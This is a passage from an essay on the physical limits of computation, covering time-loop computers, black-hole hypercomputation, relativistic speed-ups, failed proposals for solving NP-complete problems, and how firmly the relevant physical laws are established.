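Suppose a box receives a bit from its own future, flips it and sends it back. If a 0 arrives, the box sends back a 1, so a 1 should have arrived. This is a version of the grandfather paradox, in which a time traveller kills their own grandfather. In 1991 David Deutsch removed the contradiction by using probabilities. If the bit arrives as 1 with probability *p*, it leaves as 1 with probability 1 − *p*. These probabilities must be equal, so *p* is ½ and the box is equally likely to receive a 0 or a 1. Deutsch proved that every loop has at least one consistent set of probabilities.

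A machine can use this rule to search. Suppose a lock's combination is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and it happens to be 2. The machine tests the number that arrives from the future. If the number opens the lock, the machine sends it back unchanged. If not, the machine adds one (going from 3 to 0) and sends back the result.

| Number that arrives | Number the machine sends back | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | No |
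| 1 | 2 | No |
| 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | No |

Even if the number that arrives is random, it cannot be a wrong one. The machine would send back a 3 only if 2 had failed, and 2 works, so a 3 never arrives. Without a 3 it never sends a 0, and without a 0 it never sends a 1. The number 2 is therefore certain to arrive, and the machine finds the combination with a single test.

The same design works for a satisfiability problem with 400 switches. Brute force would take about 10¹²⁰ steps, but the loop machine checks only one setting. If no setting works, the one that arrives fails the check, which shows that the problem has no solution.

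A loop could also carry back tomorrow's weather report, which would get around the limits that chaos sets on forecasting. The loop would be less useful for predicting an opponent who hears each prediction and does the opposite. That opponent acts like the box that flips its bit, so the prediction would be as random as a coin toss.

Aaronson and Watrous (2008), in *Closed Timelike Curves Make Quantum and Classical Computing Equivalent*, require the computation inside the time loop to be short, so that any speed-up comes only from the need for consistency. They give two reasons why it doesn't work to run a computation for as long as it takes and then send the answer back. Whoever receives the answer might then change the question, and a computation that lasts 10¹⁰⁰⁰ years is hardly practical just because its answer arrives early.

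### Even the Eschaton has a ceiling

Aaronson and Watrous proved that computers with such loops could efficiently solve exactly the problems in the class PSPACE. These are the yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. PSPACE includes all of NP, the problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check. It also includes problems that seem harder, such as deciding whether White can force a win within *n*² moves from a given position on an *n*-by-*n* Go board.

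Lance Fortnow suggested the design that reaches this level. In a simple example, a program passes through three states, A, B and C, and ends with the answer "yes". The machine in the loop receives a state labelled "yes" or "no". If it receives A or B, it carries out one step of the program and leaves the label unchanged. If it receives C, it sends back A with the label "yes". Since a "no" label can change to "yes" but never the reverse, the only consistent outcome is that A, B and C arrive with equal probability, always labelled "yes". The user can read the answer after one step, and the method would also work for a program with 10¹²⁰ states.

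The other half of the proof shows that loops can do no more than this. An ordinary computer can start with any *m*-bit number and apply the machine's rule 2ᵐ times. By then it must have entered a cycle, because *m* bits have only 2ᵐ possible values, and every cycle contains the answer. This could take longer than the age of the universe, but it needs little memory. Aaronson and Watrous showed that an ordinary computer can also calculate the consistent state of a quantum loop with limited memory, so quantum computers would have no advantage.

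The Eschaton would therefore still fail on large instances of problems whose memory needs grow exponentially with size. It also couldn't work out for every program whether it stops. A time loop with unlimited memory could do that, but a finite region can hold only a finite number of bits.

Even a rare fault can determine the result of a computation in a time loop. If a machine is meant to leave a bit unchanged but turns 1 into 0 once in a billion passes, the only consistent value is 0, whereas an equally rare fault in the other direction would make it 1. A version of Fortnow's design with 400 bits in the loop would need an error rate far below one in 10¹²⁰, though Aaronson and Watrous note that standard quantum error correction could achieve this in principle.

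### An infinite calculation beside a black hole

A rotating black hole seems to offer more computing power than the Eschaton has. *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times* (Etesi and Németi, 2002) describes a computer that orbits such a hole forever, searching for a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics, while its user falls in. General relativity predicts a second horizon inside the first, which the user can reach in a finite time by their own watch. By then, the user can have received signals from the computer's entire infinite future.

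The computer sends a signal only if it finds a contradiction. If the traveller reaches the inner horizon without receiving a signal, the axioms are consistent. The same method would show whether any given program stops. Even machines of this kind could not compute most functions on the whole numbers, because every design is a finite text and there are more such functions than finite texts.

The first doubt is whether the computer could last forever, as it must. It would face the same limits on energy and memory as Dyson's everlasting minds. The black hole would also evaporate unless someone kept adding mass to it.

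Light that falls in after the traveller is another danger, because it arrives at ever higher frequencies, squeezed into the last moments before the inner horizon. Etesi and Németi reply that a single yes-or-no signal carries only finite energy. They also cite a calculation that tidal forces at the inner horizon of a black hole of 10 million solar masses would stretch a body by less than one part in 10⁵⁵. But other sources keep shining even if the computer sends no signal. Wüthrich (2014), in *A quantum-information-theoretic complement to a general-relativistic implementation of a beyond-Turing computer*, warns that the traveller would burn unless that light faded quickly enough. He thinks a more serious obstacle is that nothing nearby marks the inner horizon, so the traveller can't tell whether they have crossed it, or whether the absence of a signal is the final answer.

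The design also assumes an undisturbed black hole. Gurriaran (2026) proved in *Non-linear instability of the Kerr Cauchy horizon near $i_+$* that if disturbances die away at the expected rate, the curvature of space-time grows without limit at the inner horizon. *The Strong Cosmic Censorship Conjecture* (2025) explains that this does not destroy the horizon completely, so general relativity alone may not rule out a crossing. But Etesi and Németi left out quantum effects, and *Testing the Kerr hypothesis with orbital frequencies* (2026) concludes that these may change the interior substantially.

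Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, argue that quantum effects rule out infinite speed-ups of this kind. In ordinary flat space, a user can gain time on a computer by accelerating away and back, but quantum theory predicts that an accelerating observer feels heat. If the user can survive a temperature *T* for a time *t*, then:

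ln(speed-up) ≤ π*kTt*/ħ

At 300 kelvin this allows a factor of *e* to the power 120 trillion in one second, so it isn't a restriction in practice. The factor is still finite, though, and Borsten and Kim find similar limits in several other space-times.

A finite speed-up from relativity would be of little use to an AI. It shortens the user's wait without reducing the computer's work, and an AI could get the same benefit by switching itself off until the answer was ready.

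### The cost that inventors leave out

Aaronson surveyed 13 kinds of proposal for solving NP-complete problems, the hardest in NP. Many fail because their inventors ignored a resource requirement that grows exponentially, or assumed that matter can be divided or measured without limit.

Aaronson used glass plates, copper rods and soap to test the popular belief that a soap film between pegs on two plates will form the shortest network joining the pegs. Finding that network is an NP-hard problem. The film usually did form the shortest network with three or four pegs, but with more it often settled into a longer one, and dipping the same pegs twice could give different results.

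Another proposal is to leave a computer running at home and travel at nearly the speed of light until it finishes. For a million years to pass at home during one year on board, each kilogram of the ship would need about 9 × 10²² joules, roughly what the world's power stations generate in 800 years. Each extra switch in a brute-force search doubles the computer's running time, and so doubles the energy needed to keep the traveller's wait the same.

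In some designs, a machine takes one second for its first step, half a second for the next, a quarter for the one after, and so on, finishing infinitely many steps in two seconds. After about 144 steps, each step would be shorter than the Planck time, below which present ideas of time probably stop working.

Quantum computers fail for a subtler reason. They can represent every setting of the switches at once, but a measurement shows only one. Because the equations of quantum mechanics are linear, the probability of measuring the right setting can't grow quickly enough. Brute-force quantum search takes about 2 to the power *n*/2 steps for *n* switches, so 10¹²⁰ steps would handle about 800 switches instead of 400.

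Aaronson proposed that physicists might treat the hardness of NP-complete problems as a physical principle, like the impossibility of perpetual motion. *Semiclassical Gravity Efficiently Solves NP-Complete Problems* (Fox, Karamchedu and Mygdalas, 2026) applies this idea to gravity. No experiment has yet shown definitively that gravity follows quantum rules. If it doesn't, and responds only to the average behaviour of quantum matter, a particle's own gravity makes its equation nonlinear. Repeating the process can then pull two almost identical states apart. If each pass widened the gap by 10%, about 2,900 passes would solve the 400-switch problem by separating states that initially differed by one part in 2⁴⁰⁰.

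Fox and colleagues conclude that gravity is probably quantum. But their argument assumes that nature has no fast way to solve these problems, so it can't also be evidence that new physics will leave the limits in place. The method would also need extreme precision. Aaronson had already pointed out that a process that magnifies tiny differences may also magnify tiny errors.

### How firm are the laws?

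The physical caps depend on laws with very different records. This table ranks them roughly from the best tested to the least.

| What the law caps | Law | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How fast distant parts can communicate | Nothing outruns light | In 2017, gravitational waves and gamma rays from one collision arrived 1.7 seconds apart after about 130 million years |
| Distinguishable states per second | Quantum mechanics is linear | A 1989 test on beryllium limited any nonlinear part to 4 parts in 10²⁷ of the nuclear binding energy |
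| Heat per erased bit | The second law of thermodynamics | No known large-scale exception, and direct tests of erasure agree to within a few percent |
| Matter in one place before it collapses | General relativity | Two orbiting pulsars lose energy as predicted to about 0.01%, but tests inside black holes are impossible from outside |
| Bits in a region | The second law applied to black holes | Strong theoretical support, but no direct test |
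| All future computation | Dark energy stays constant | Observations fit this fairly well, but the 2025 DESI results hint that it may be weakening |

The halting problem and Gödel's theorem are omitted because they are matters of logic, which no measurement could overturn. The hardness of NP-complete problems rests partly on an unproved mathematical conjecture, so it could be disproved without any new physics.

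A cap can also be weak when the law behind it is firm, because it may depend on other assumptions. In 1873 Ernst Abbe calculated that an ordinary light microscope cannot separate details much smaller than half a wavelength. Later microscopes separated such details by making neighbouring molecules glow at different times. This broke no law of light, because Abbe's limit had assumed that everything glowed at once. Similarly, reversible computing gets around Landauer's limit, and Jordan's design gets around Lloyd's limit on operations.

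### Should we expect surprises?

In 1862 the physicist Lord Kelvin assumed that the Sun's heat came from gravity and estimated that it had almost certainly shone for less than 500 million years. It has shone for about 4.6 billion years, because nuclear fusion, which he did not know about, supplies far more energy than gravity. In 1835 Auguste Comte declared that nobody could learn what the stars are made of, but within 30 years chemists were identifying elements from starlight.

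These examples are a biased sample, because people better remember the claims of impossibility that turned out to be wrong. The Paris Academy of Sciences stopped examining perpetual motion machines in 1775, and that decision still looks right. Even correcting Kelvin's mistake did not require giving up the conservation of energy.

The lack of a quantum theory of gravity is a better reason for caution. Aaronson notes that many candidate theories have no ordinary notion of time, so nobody can yet define what it means to give a computer an input and later receive an output. Researchers have worked out the computing power of one simplified version of gravity, with only two dimensions of space, and found it the same as that of a standard quantum computer, but the real theory might be different.

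However, new theories have kept the successful predictions of the old ones. Einstein's corrections to Newton's laws of motion are less than one part in a trillion for an airliner. New physics is also most likely to appear under extreme conditions. The largest particle collider reaches about a quadrillionth of the Planck energy, where quantum gravity should become important. A computer made of ordinary atoms would operate at far lower energies still.

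New theories can also impose limits. Relativity introduced a maximum speed and quantum mechanics a minimum uncertainty, neither of which existed in Newton's physics. The two theories also revealed new resources. According to relativity, a kilogram of matter contains about 3 billion times as much energy as burning a kilogram of coal releases.

The argument from old predictions is weaker for computation than for airliners, because a computer can repeat a tiny effect many times. A nonlinear term too small for present experiments to detect could in principle have enormous consequences, if engineers could keep noise from swamping it. Still, the first four rows of the table look much safer than the last two, and better astronomy alone could change the last row.

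### What the right knowledge could achieve

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch holds that anything the laws of nature do not forbid is achievable with the right knowledge. He argues that if some transformation of matter stayed impossible whatever anyone knew, that impossibility would be a regularity in nature, and so itself a law.

If he is right, engineering difficulties alone can't permanently prevent us from building a weakly godlike machine. But the principle doesn't provide the knowledge needed to build one. For example, no law of physics prevents a machine from typing the 400-bit key to a well-made code, and anyone who knows the key can type it in seconds, but a machine that has to search for the key might never find it.

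Deutsch's principle also refers to the true laws of physics, while "weakly godlike" refers to the known ones. Nobody knows how to contain Lloyd's ultimate laptop, a kilogram of matter turned into computing radiation. By Deutsch's reasoning, either it can be contained or a law forbids it, perhaps an undiscovered one. A machine that reached every known limit might therefore be impossible, even if no known law forbids it.
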